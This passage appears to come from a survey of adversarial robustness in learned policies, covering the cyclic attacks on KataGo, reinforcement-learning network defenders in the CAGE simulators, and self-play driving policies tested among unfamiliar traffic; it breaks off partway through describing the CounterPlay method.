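In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches ahead along the most promising suggestions. The amount of search is measured in "visits" and can range from one, which amounts to playing the network's top suggestion without looking ahead, to millions.

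The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their adversary learned much as KataGo had, through repeated games and search, with a few changes:

- It played against a frozen KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. An ordinary program would assume that the opponent thinks as it does.
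- It started from a random network and first met early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

The adversary started as a random network and lost almost every game at first, so the results alone gave it little information. It could still learn from its losses because it was also trained to predict details such as which player would own each point on the board.

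The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and under the scoring rules KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It had trained for only 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor, here a V100), or 0.13% of KataGo's training.

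Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a far more serious weakness.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary uses what researchers call the cyclic attack. It starts with a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside until it can fill the last empty point beside it and capture the whole ring.

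A human player can easily defend against this attack. The group inside the ring has few empty points next to it, so KataGo only has to capture that group before the adversary closes in. KataGo has plenty of time to do this, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo's search was increased to ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but a later estimate that accounted for the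 extra search in KataGo's recent training lowered it to 10%.

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among very strong players of games like Go.

KataGo's record could hardly have revealed the problem, because a weakness that few opponents exploit has little effect on an average win rate. People had used the program as a sparring partner and analyst since 2019, but its opponents were all trying to play good Go, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

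### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and it plays too badly to win such games through ordinary play.

A person could transfer the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on several programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the closed-source FineArt.

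### Three defences and their new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. They checked each defended program against the old adversary, then trained new adversaries against it. The table gives results for the new adversaries, all of which used 600 visits per move. The training compute includes that of any earlier network the adversary started from.

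| Defended program | New adversary | Adversary's win rate, by the program's visits | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Same | Cyclic, one fixed shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from both attacks above | Cyclic, large ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
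| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Same | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Same | Cyclic, begins by passing | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, small inner groups | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

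The old adversary never beat the December 2023 version, which had received about three times as much of this training, but two new adversaries did. One always built almost the same shape inside the ring, perhaps because the defence had left little else to exploit. The other used no ring and instead led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo would normally recapture one. The rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier board position, which ruled out the recapture and brought a dead group of the adversary's back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, and giving up the stones would have gained it nothing even without the rule.

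In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the program's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the other attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that makes a larger, oblong ring. They started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 version. The further training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the defended program.

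Extra search protects KataGo better against the gift than against the ring. The loss comes only a few moves after the gift, so a search of that part of the board soon finds it. With a ring, KataGo can make the decisive mistake long before the capture, and its search is unlikely to examine a group that the network already rates as safe.

The second defence was meant to cover more attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's games in each round were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill.

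KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against and kept beating the earlier ones. With a moderate amount of search, the final version lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Every adversary used a ring but varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. A human who could beat one adversary would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original version won 66% of games against the defended one.

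KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With heavy search, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

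The old adversary had never played the transformer but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training alone took 409 GPU-days, against 563 for the transformer. The adversary's relative training compute in the table is high because the transformer had received so little training. The new adversary also beat a convolutional network trained in the same way, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

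In one position on a small 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning, although Black had a winning position. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone, which broke the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%, which was about right.

They suspect self-play is the cause. In self-play both sides have the same blind spot, so if one side builds a vulnerable ring, the other fails to attack it and neither learns that the ring is dangerous. In this experiment, more self-play made the transformer and the comparison network stronger, but they also lost more often to the original adversary.

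Strength seemed to protect programs where their play was close to perfect. The ring and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 by 11. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, but no program is close to perfect play on a full-sized board.

### A mixed network and the old adversary

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They took 24 positions from the original attack, each already containing a ring, and had the old adversary play 30 games from each. It won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from the same human games, so the difference comes from their design.

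The network's design can therefore help a program recognise the kind of ring that the old adversary makes. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's later versions did even better against the old adversary, losing no games to it, but new adversaries beat them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still lists adversarial policies among the known imperfections of programs like KataGo.

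### What an attack can establish

Tseng and colleagues define a measure of how hard a policy is to exploit. For a policy $\pi$, it is the least computing power anyone needs to train an adversary that wins at least a given share of games:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_\alpha \{\, C(\alpha) : \Pr[\alpha \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p \,\},$$

where $C(\alpha)$ is the cost of training adversary $\alpha$, which may use no more computing power per move than $\pi$ does. With $p = 0.5$, the answer is never more than the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because a policy wins half of its games against its own copy.

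Every successful attack puts an upper limit on $R_p$, but an unsuccessful attack gives no lower limit, as the nine-round defence illustrates. Against the program at 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate, while the ninth-round adversary won 59% of games. A tester who had trained only the separate adversary might have declared the program safe at high search.

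It is also hard to know when to stop looking for an attack. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against heavy search. In the nine-round defence, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they were trained to beat. Those programs looked robust, but the ninth adversary beat them too.

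Methods that need less computation would let a tester try many more attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, published in December 2025, describes one called MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations in which a policy fails. It collects a varied set of these situations and does not depend on how the policy works internally. This could find weaknesses faster, but it does not show that an opponent could bring these situations about in play.

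### Access, cost and harm

The attackers had unusual advantages, since they could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and the network never changed. An attacker with a few games against a hidden, regularly updated program would have a much harder task, as the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest. But Pelrine needed no access to the bot he beat, because he had already learned the idea from the attack on an open program. Gleave and colleagues also point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. An attacker would then have a fixed target, as the attackers of KataGo did.

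A defender could instead keep retraining. This looks promising in the nine-round experiment, where each round of defence took about 31 GPU-days on average and each round of attack about 568. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the balance favours attackers, because an attack often takes a small fraction of the compute used for the victim's whole training. Both comparisons are correct, but the first matters more if the defender can respond to each attack before it does much damage. A defender who has to see an attack before training against it will suffer some losses first, and these matter far more when the system drives a vehicle than when it plays Go.

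The defences did make KataGo harder to exploit. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and none of the new adversaries won as often against a retrained KataGo at that setting. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training against a larger and more varied set of attacks or replacing plain self-play with the population methods of the previous section.

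Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in many other settings, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the programs are far stronger than people. The earlier results with simulated robots show that the problem is not confined to Go, but those robots had limited skill.

Losing a game of Go also harms nobody. These experiments measured win rates, and in a zero-sum game a falling win rate shows only that the policy's safety floor is lower than its record suggested. Tseng and colleagues offer a standard closer to ordinary ideas of safety, calling a system human-robust if it never fails in a way that a person of ordinary skill would reliably have avoided by taking over at the right moment. Every defended program failed this test, since an amateur who took over in time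 would have captured the stones inside the ring or declined to give the gift.

That standard also helps where some harm is unavoidable. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in driving. A collision is therefore evidence of a fault in the policy mainly when an ordinary driver would have avoided it.

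## Network defenders trained against scripted attackers

The adversaries that beat KataGo were trained to beat it, but in a simulated computer network, a trained defender failed against an attacker that differed from a familiar one only in being slower. Such defenders are policies that watch a network for intruders and respond, for example by wiping an infected machine. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, the most widely used of which are from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions.

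### The CAGE Challenge 2 network

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge. The network has 13 machines in three subnets: one for ordinary users, one for the servers that support them, and one for the equipment that runs a factory. The attacker starts with root access, meaning full control, on one user machine, and the defender cannot remove it. To take over another machine, the attacker must find it, scan it for services, exploit a weakness and gain root access. Its goal is to disrupt the operational server in the third subnet.

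The defender sees only part of what is happening and takes one action per step. It can inspect a machine, set up a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time, or remove an intruder that does not yet have root access. It can also restore a machine to a clean state, which removes any intruder but interrupts the machine's work. The score for each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - r - 10\,d,$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers on which the attacker has root access, $r$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. A perfect score is 0.

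The organisers supplied two attackers that follow fixed rules. B-line has the network layout from the start and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain root access on every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third program does nothing, to test whether the defender reacts to threats that aren't there.

The score combines the harm done by the attacker with a penalty for defending, so it gives only a rough limit on the harm. Disrupting the operational server lowers the score by at least 11 points, because the root access it requires is also penalised. An average score of −13.76 could therefore reflect anywhere from zero to 1.25 disruptions per game.

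### One expert for each attacker

According to Kiely and colleagues, a defender trained against one attacker does poorly against others, while a single policy trained against all of them does worse against each than a specialist would. Cardiff University's entry avoided this trade-off by training separate expert policies against the attackers B-line and Meander and using a hand-written rule to choose between them during play.

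Cardiff's defender had the best total score in the competition. In games of 30, 50 and 100 steps, it averaged −3.47, −6.41 and −13.76 against B-line and −5.64, −8.69 and −16.60 against Meander, for a total of −54.57. Kiely and colleagues concluded that designs like this, which combine specialists with a selector, were the most capable of those submitted.

The design depends on the selector choosing the right expert. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Highnam and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse their winning entry to the first CAGE challenge performed when its selector chose the wrong expert. That entry also had one expert per attacker, but its selector was learned.

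| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line expert | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander expert | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Learned selector | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Selector told which attacker it faces | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Expert chosen at random | −41.68 | −33.52 |

The learned selector did almost exactly as well as one that was told which attacker it faced. But it met the same two attackers in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a third attacker. If a selector used the B-line expert in only one game out of ten against Meander, the average loss would rise from 7.06 to about 12.5 points.

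### The slowed attackers

In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested Cardiff's defender against slower versions of the attackers B-line and Meander. On each turn, the slower attacker had a 50% chance of doing nothing and otherwise made its usual move. Without retraining, the defender's score fell by 1,982% in the worst case. King and colleagues compare this test to a defender that has trained against automated attacks and then meets a slower human attacker.

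The failure came from the selector, which chose the B-line expert when the slowed Meander attacked. That expert had never learned to defend against an attacker that works through every machine in a subnet.

Slowness alone can cause this mistake, as a made-up rule shows. Suppose Meander scans a new machine on each of its first four turns, while B-line scans only one or two. A selector could then identify Meander by checking for at least three scans in four turns. This rule never fails with the original attackers. But if Meander has a 50% chance of skipping each turn, it makes three or more scans in only 31% of games, and the selector would mistake it for B-line in the other 69%.

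The change to the attacker is large in total variation distance, because the attacker behaves differently on half its turns, though King and colleagues call it minor. Any bound on the added risk that covered such a large change would have been too loose to be useful. On each of those turns the attacker did nothing instead of attacking, which should have made the defender's job easier. The weaker attacker did more damage because its behaviour led the defender to switch to the wrong policy.

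A selector with two experts must choose one of them even when the attacker matches neither, but BPR+ learns a new model when the rewards it receives are unlikely under every strategy it knows. A network defender could similarly fall back on a general policy when an attacker looks unfamiliar, but it would need to detect the mismatch before the attacker had taken over many machines.

The percentage looks so large partly because Cardiff's defender normally loses so few points. A 1,982% increase makes a loss almost 21 times as large, which would turn the defender's usual scores against Meander into about −117 in a 30-step game or −346 in a 100-step game. If the usual loss had been 50 points, the same 112-point drop in the 30-step game would have been an increase of only 224%.

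Even so, the fall reflects real harm within the simulation. Restoring machines deducts at most 1 point per step, or 30 points in a 30-step game, so most of a 117-point loss must come from the attacker controlling machines or disrupting the operational server. The total does not show how much each contributed. Root access on all four servers would deduct 4 points per step, enough to explain the loss without any disruption.

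### How the graph-based defender fared

King and colleagues ran the same test on their own defender, which represents the network as a graph. Machines, files, open connections and subnets are nodes, and the links between them are edges. A graph neural network updates its description of each node by combining it with the descriptions of neighbouring nodes. After two rounds of updates, a machine's description also reflects its neighbours and their neighbours. The policy uses these descriptions to choose an action.

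This defender scored 50% better against the slowed B-line than against the original, and slightly better or about the same against the slowed Meander. In the ordinary competition games, its total of −57.30 was a little worse than Cardiff's −54.57, so the ranking against the original attackers did not predict which defender would cope with slower ones.

King and colleagues credit the graph, which they argue leads the policy to learn more general relationships between machines. But unlike the other defender, the graph-based one is a single policy trained against both attackers, one chosen at random for each game, so it has no selector that could choose the wrong expert. Separating the two explanations would require testing a single policy without a graph, or a pair of graph-based experts with a selector.

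In another experiment, they trained graph-based defenders against only one of the two attackers and tested them against both. Against the unfamiliar attacker, these defenders did about as well as an earlier defender that did not use a graph in this way. This suggests that the graph is not enough by itself, and that training against both attackers may have mattered more.

The version that handled the slowed attackers depends on the order of the machines, because it joins their descriptions into one list of fixed length and order. When King and colleagues renumbered the machines in the simulator, this version's score fell to −1,950.72, barely better than the −1,999.41 for random actions. Two other versions apply the same calculation to each machine separately, so renumbering changed their scores by less than 2%. They did slightly worse in the ordinary games, scoring −60.14 and −62.08. The slowed-attacker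 test did not include them, so no version has been shown to withstand both changes.

The test also used only two new attackers, both slowed in the same way, and the researchers who ran it had built one of the defenders. Neither attacker had trained to exploit its opponent. The results show that Cardiff's selector was fragile, but they provide little evidence of how the graph-based defender would perform against an adaptive adversary.

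### When the attacker also learns

Some researchers replace scripted attackers with ones that learn alongside the defender. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) uses a four-node network: the attacker's computer, two machines in the middle and a target that holds data. Each of the defender's machines has a strength from 0 to 9 against each of four attack types, and a detection rating on the same scale.

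On each turn, the attacker can inspect a machine or strengthen one type of attack on it, and the defender raises one defence or detection rating. The attacker takes over the machine once the attack is stronger than the matching defence. If an attack fails, the defender has a 10% chance of detecting it for each point of the detection rating. The attacker wins if it takes over the target and loses if the defender detects it, so the attacker's win rate measures how often the defence fails.

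Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the learned policies settled quickly and were mostly deterministic, meaning they nearly always took the same action in the same situation. The defender learned to predict which machine the attacker would target next and strengthen it in advance. This works only while the attacker stays predictable. If there are two routes to the target and the defender always protects the left one, an attacker that can learn will switch to the right one.

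When both sides learned together, their policies settled after about 1,000 rounds of training in two scenarios with strong defences and weak detection. These policies were stochastic, giving several actions a significant probability in the same situation, which made them harder to exploit. In the third, where defences and detection were both weak, the attacker's win rate swung up and down by growing amounts. Hammar and Stadler interpret this as each side overfitting to the other's latest policy.

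Hammar and Stadler had tried to prevent these swings with a pool of past opponents. Every 50 rounds they added the current attacker and defender to the pool, and both sides trained partly against opponents drawn from it. They conclude that the pool was not enough in the third scenario. They did not report a comparison without it, so it may still have reduced the swings. A defender taken from such a run could be strong or weak depending on when training stopped.

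### What a CAGE score measures

In the fourth CAGE challenge, five defenders share a larger network whose layout changes from game to game. The score depends mainly on how much the work of simulated users is disrupted. KEEP, a version of King and colleagues' graph-based defender, came fifth overall and first among entries without hand-written rules. Rice and colleagues audited the scores of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, a defender with a hierarchy of policies.

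A policy that chooses its actions at random gets a different score each time it plays, even on the same networks. For KEEP, this randomness accounted for 88.9% of the variation between games. Its average over 100 games had a standard error of 6.3 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries in the competition. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the result does not show which was better. The challenge's evaluation program does not fix this randomness, so nobody can reproduce a published average exactly.

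The score also includes a penalty that the challenge's reward tables do not list. Each request to restore a machine deducts 1 point, even if the simulator ignores the request because the defender is still busy with an earlier action. These penalties made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and accounted for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert, so most of the gap came from how often each defender requested restores. A lower score in this benchmark does not necessarily mean the attacker did more damage.

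These findings do not carry over directly to the slowed-attacker experiment, which used the second challenge. Every action in that challenge finishes in one step, so the simulator never ignores a defender's request because an earlier action is still running. The organisers also tested each entry over 1,000 games per condition and published confidence intervals. But Rice and colleagues cite a separate study that found other faults in that simulator, including inconsistent rewards.

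Their audit also tested the defenders against attackers that KEEP had not trained with. KEEP did better against seven of eight scripted attackers from another project than against the standard one, and slightly worse against the eighth. These results are broader evidence of robustness than those from the two slowed attackers. Rice and colleagues also wrote an attacker that gains root access faster and returns more often to machines it already controls. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. This attacker was designed to be more dangerous, unlike the slowed Meander, so the lower scores alone do not show a fault in the defenders.

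H-MARL Expert outperformed KEEP against both attackers, but a ranking against one attacker may not hold against another. Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results for this challenge, and the three that ranked defenders used only the standard attacker.

Retraining KEEP against the new attacker recovered at most about a tenth of the original loss, with average score gains of 26, 72 and 109 points in three runs. Against a milder version of the attacker, one run improved the score by 70 points and the other two lowered it by 52 and 124. The runs differed only in their random seeds. An operator who retrains a defender after attackers change therefore needs to test each retrained version before using it, because it may protect the network less well than the one it replaces.

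## Self-play driving policies in unfamiliar traffic

A driving policy can collide with harmless drivers if it learned to drive among cars with different habits, even though it rarely faces a deliberate attacker like a network intruder. Researchers test for this in simulation, where they have to choose a model for the rest of the traffic. A policy that drives safely with one traffic model may crash with another.

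### One policy in every car

In self-play for driving, a single neural network controls every car in the simulator. Each car has its own destination and view of the road, so the cars behave differently. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a policy this way in PufferDrive, a fast simulator that represents traffic as rectangles moving on a map. Ten times a second, each car observes its own state, up to 31 nearby road users and 128 pieces of road, and chooses among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. It gains reward for reaching its goal and loses reward for colliding or leaving the road. The learning algorithm, PPO, updates the shared network using every car's experience.

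Training lasted $10^{11}$ agent steps, each a tenth of a second of driving by one car. This adds up to about 317 years of driving and took roughly 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

During training, the policy shared the road only with copies of itself. Copies that learn together can settle on any convention that works among themselves, like the Overcooked agents that always moved clockwise around their kitchen. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

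### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, which Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, tests a policy among drivers it did not train with. The policy controls one car, and one of eight traffic models controls the others. Most earlier benchmarks used only the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\big).$$

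Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it aims for, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $s^*$ the gap it tries to keep and $a$ its maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ determines how early the car reduces its acceleration as it approaches $v_0$. On an empty road, the car speeds up to $v_0$. If the gap shrinks to $s^*$, the last term reaches 1 and the car slows down. The car follows the centre of its lane and does not negotiate with other road users.

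Two of the other models are based on human driving. One replays the paths that drivers took in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, so its cars follow the same paths whatever the tested car does. The other, SMART, is a network trained to imitate drivers in the same dataset, and its cars react to the tested car.

The remaining five models come from self-play. One is the plain policy described above. A second network, whose driving style the researchers can set, provides an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver, and the fifth model mixes these three styles. The plain policy produces the least realistic traffic of all. On a measure of resemblance to recorded driving, it scores 0.64, compared with 0.67 for IDM, 0.74 for SMART and 0.80 for the recordings themselves.

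The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 recorded scenes. One is a random sample. The other, the interactive set, contains scenes with features such as crossing paths, near misses and dense traffic. A run scores 0 if the tested car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise it scores up to 100, with half the weight on driving in line with the lane and the rest on staying near the lane's centre and on comfort.

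A car is at fault if it drives into a stationary car or a car ahead of it, but not if another car hits it while it is stationary. In other collisions from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes.

### More collisions in other traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues used the interactive scenes to test versions of the plain policy saved throughout training. Among copies of itself, every version had an at-fault collision rate close to zero. In IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over the $10^{11}$ training steps. The gap was even larger for a second policy with a more detailed reward that covered comfort and lane-keeping. Across all eight kinds of traffic, the plain policy caused the fewest collisions among copies of itself and the most among replayed human drivers.

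The plain policy's score on the interactive scenes also fell, from 59.5 in its own traffic to 46.7 with IDM and 38.8 with replayed drivers. But it scored 58.4 among the aggressive drivers, who were just as unfamiliar. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they train with.

### How much of the drop is difficulty

Some traffic may simply be harder to drive in, so the table compares the plain policy's scores with those of other planners, the systems that drive the tested car. These are SMART and two rule-based planners, IDM itself and PDM. PDM generates 15 IDM-style plans at different speeds and follows the best one. The percentages give the change from the first column.

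| Planner | Plain self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 (−22%) | 38.8 (−35%) |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 (−27%) | 12.1 (−41%) |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 (−17%) | 20.6 (−29%) |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 (−17%) | 37.7 (+13%) |

IDM and PDM are fixed rules that were never trained, so they can't have overfitted to self-play traffic. Their scores still fell by about the same proportion as the plain policy's. IDM scored higher in self-play traffic than among copies of itself, probably because self-play cars are good at avoiding collisions, which makes driving easier for the cars around them.

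Replayed cars are a harder test because they follow a recording and don't brake for the tested car, even where a human driver would have. Some of the resulting collisions don't count as the tested car's fault under the fault rules, but any collision ends the run before the car reaches its goal, so the score is still 0. SMART, the only planner that had learned from human driving, was also the only one to do better with replayed drivers than in self-play traffic, which suggests that familiarity with the traffic matters too.

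A policy can also score low without crashing. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of the style-setting policy, which produces the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. In 8,000 runs on the interactive scenes, it ran out of time in 23.1%, caused a collision in 3.8%, was in a collision without being at fault in 4.5% and left the road in 0.2%. It scored 60.6 among copies of itself with the same normal style and 66.8 in the plain policy's traffic, so unfamiliar traffic can even be easier.

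The collision rates are therefore better evidence about safety than the scores, but they also need a comparison, because SMART collided more often in IDM traffic too. In a more informative test by Cornelisse and colleagues, a self-play policy collided in 1.0% of runs among copies of itself and in 2.7% among replayed human drivers. Policies trained against the replayed drivers collided in 0.2–0.3% of runs with those drivers and in 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. Each kind of policy did better in the kind of traffic it had trained in, whereas both should have done worse in replayed traffic if it were simply harder. The comparison is imperfect because each policy supplies its own traffic in the self-play test, but it supports the claim of overfitting more directly than BehaviorBench's scores do.

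### Varying the drivers within self-play

GigaFlow, a self-play system that Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent overfitting by giving the copies different preferences. At the start of each run, every car draws random weights for the parts of its reward, such as the penalties for collisions and for harsh braking. The car's reward at each step is

$$r = \sum_j c_j r_j,$$

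where $r_j$ is one part of the reward and $c_j$ its weight. The network receives the weights as an input, so one policy learns to drive well under many different rewards. This is reward conditioning. A car with a low collision weight takes risks, and the others have to learn to cope with it. After training, the designer fixes the weights to choose a driving style. BehaviorBench's aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are three settings of a network trained in this way.

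GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites its result of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in self-play. Its results in Waymo scenes with IDM traffic are more relevant to drift. GigaFlow collided in 0.43% of those runs, while the recorded human paths, driven through the same traffic, collided in 0.61%. This performance in traffic it hadn't trained in is the best evidence for GigaFlow's approach, but reward conditioning may not fully explain it, because the system also varied the cars' handling and trained on an enormous scale.

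Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, with networks a tenth the size. Their two policies collided in 2.20% and 4.32% of runs in the same kind of test. They also found that reward conditioning had produced a real variety of drivers. In 49% of collisions during training, at least one car had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car.

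However, varying the drivers' preferences does not necessarily vary their conventions. In 63 scenes, Sisask and colleagues had two copies of their policy approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The copies never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line changed who gave way in only one scene. The policy had received no reward for obeying the line and had evidently learned some other rule. That rule could cause a crash if a human on the main road expects to go first.

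Some failures in CARLA, another driving simulator, came from relying on the other driver to cooperate. The policy would pull out to overtake when there was an oncoming car. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the reasons their policies fell short of GigaFlow.

In BehaviorBench, the reward-conditioned policy scored 55.7 with replayed drivers, compared with 38.8 for the plain policy. In IDM traffic, the gap was much smaller, at 49.0 to 46.7. The reward-conditioned policy's training also rewarded lane-keeping, which counts heavily in the score, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of meeting more varied drivers.

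### Using rules first and self-play as a backup

Distelzweig and colleagues propose a hybrid that uses PDM in ordinary traffic and the plain self-play policy when PDM has no acceptable plan. At each step, PDM predicts the next four seconds, assuming every other car keeps its speed and direction. It scores its 15 plans for safety, progress and comfort. If at least one is acceptable, the car follows the best. If every plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy suggests several actions. The hybrid simulates each for one second and picks the one with the best result.

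On the interactive scenes, the hybrid raised the score from 46.7 to 48.5 in IDM traffic and from 38.8 to 41.7 with replayed drivers, but it did slightly worse than the plain policy in that policy's own traffic. The improvement was clearer on nuPlan, an established benchmark with IDM traffic and mostly routine driving. The collision subscore (100 is perfect) was 91.5 for a plain self-play policy trained on nuPlan's maps and 98.4 for the hybrid. But PDM alone reached 97.9, so most of the protection came from the rules. Those rules also assume that other cars will keep a steady speed, so a sudden change invalidates their four-second prediction.

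### Going back to before the failure

The method that Wei and colleagues published in September 2026 starts from the reward-conditioned policy and concentrates on the tasks it still fails. CounterPlay has five steps:

1. When a car fails during self-play, choose an earlier moment from which to try again. The network already estimates future reward at each moment, so the method finds the highest estimate in the seconds before the failure and the estimate at the failure itself. It goes back to the latest saved moment when the estimate was at least halfway between the two.
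2. From there, run the scene once with the car's original driving style and once with each of five styles from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their styles but can react.
3. Accept a retry only if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road, and no other car has a collision or leaves the road when it would not have done so, or sooner than it would have done, in the run with the original style.
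4. Repeat the best retry with new random draws, and discard it if it fails.
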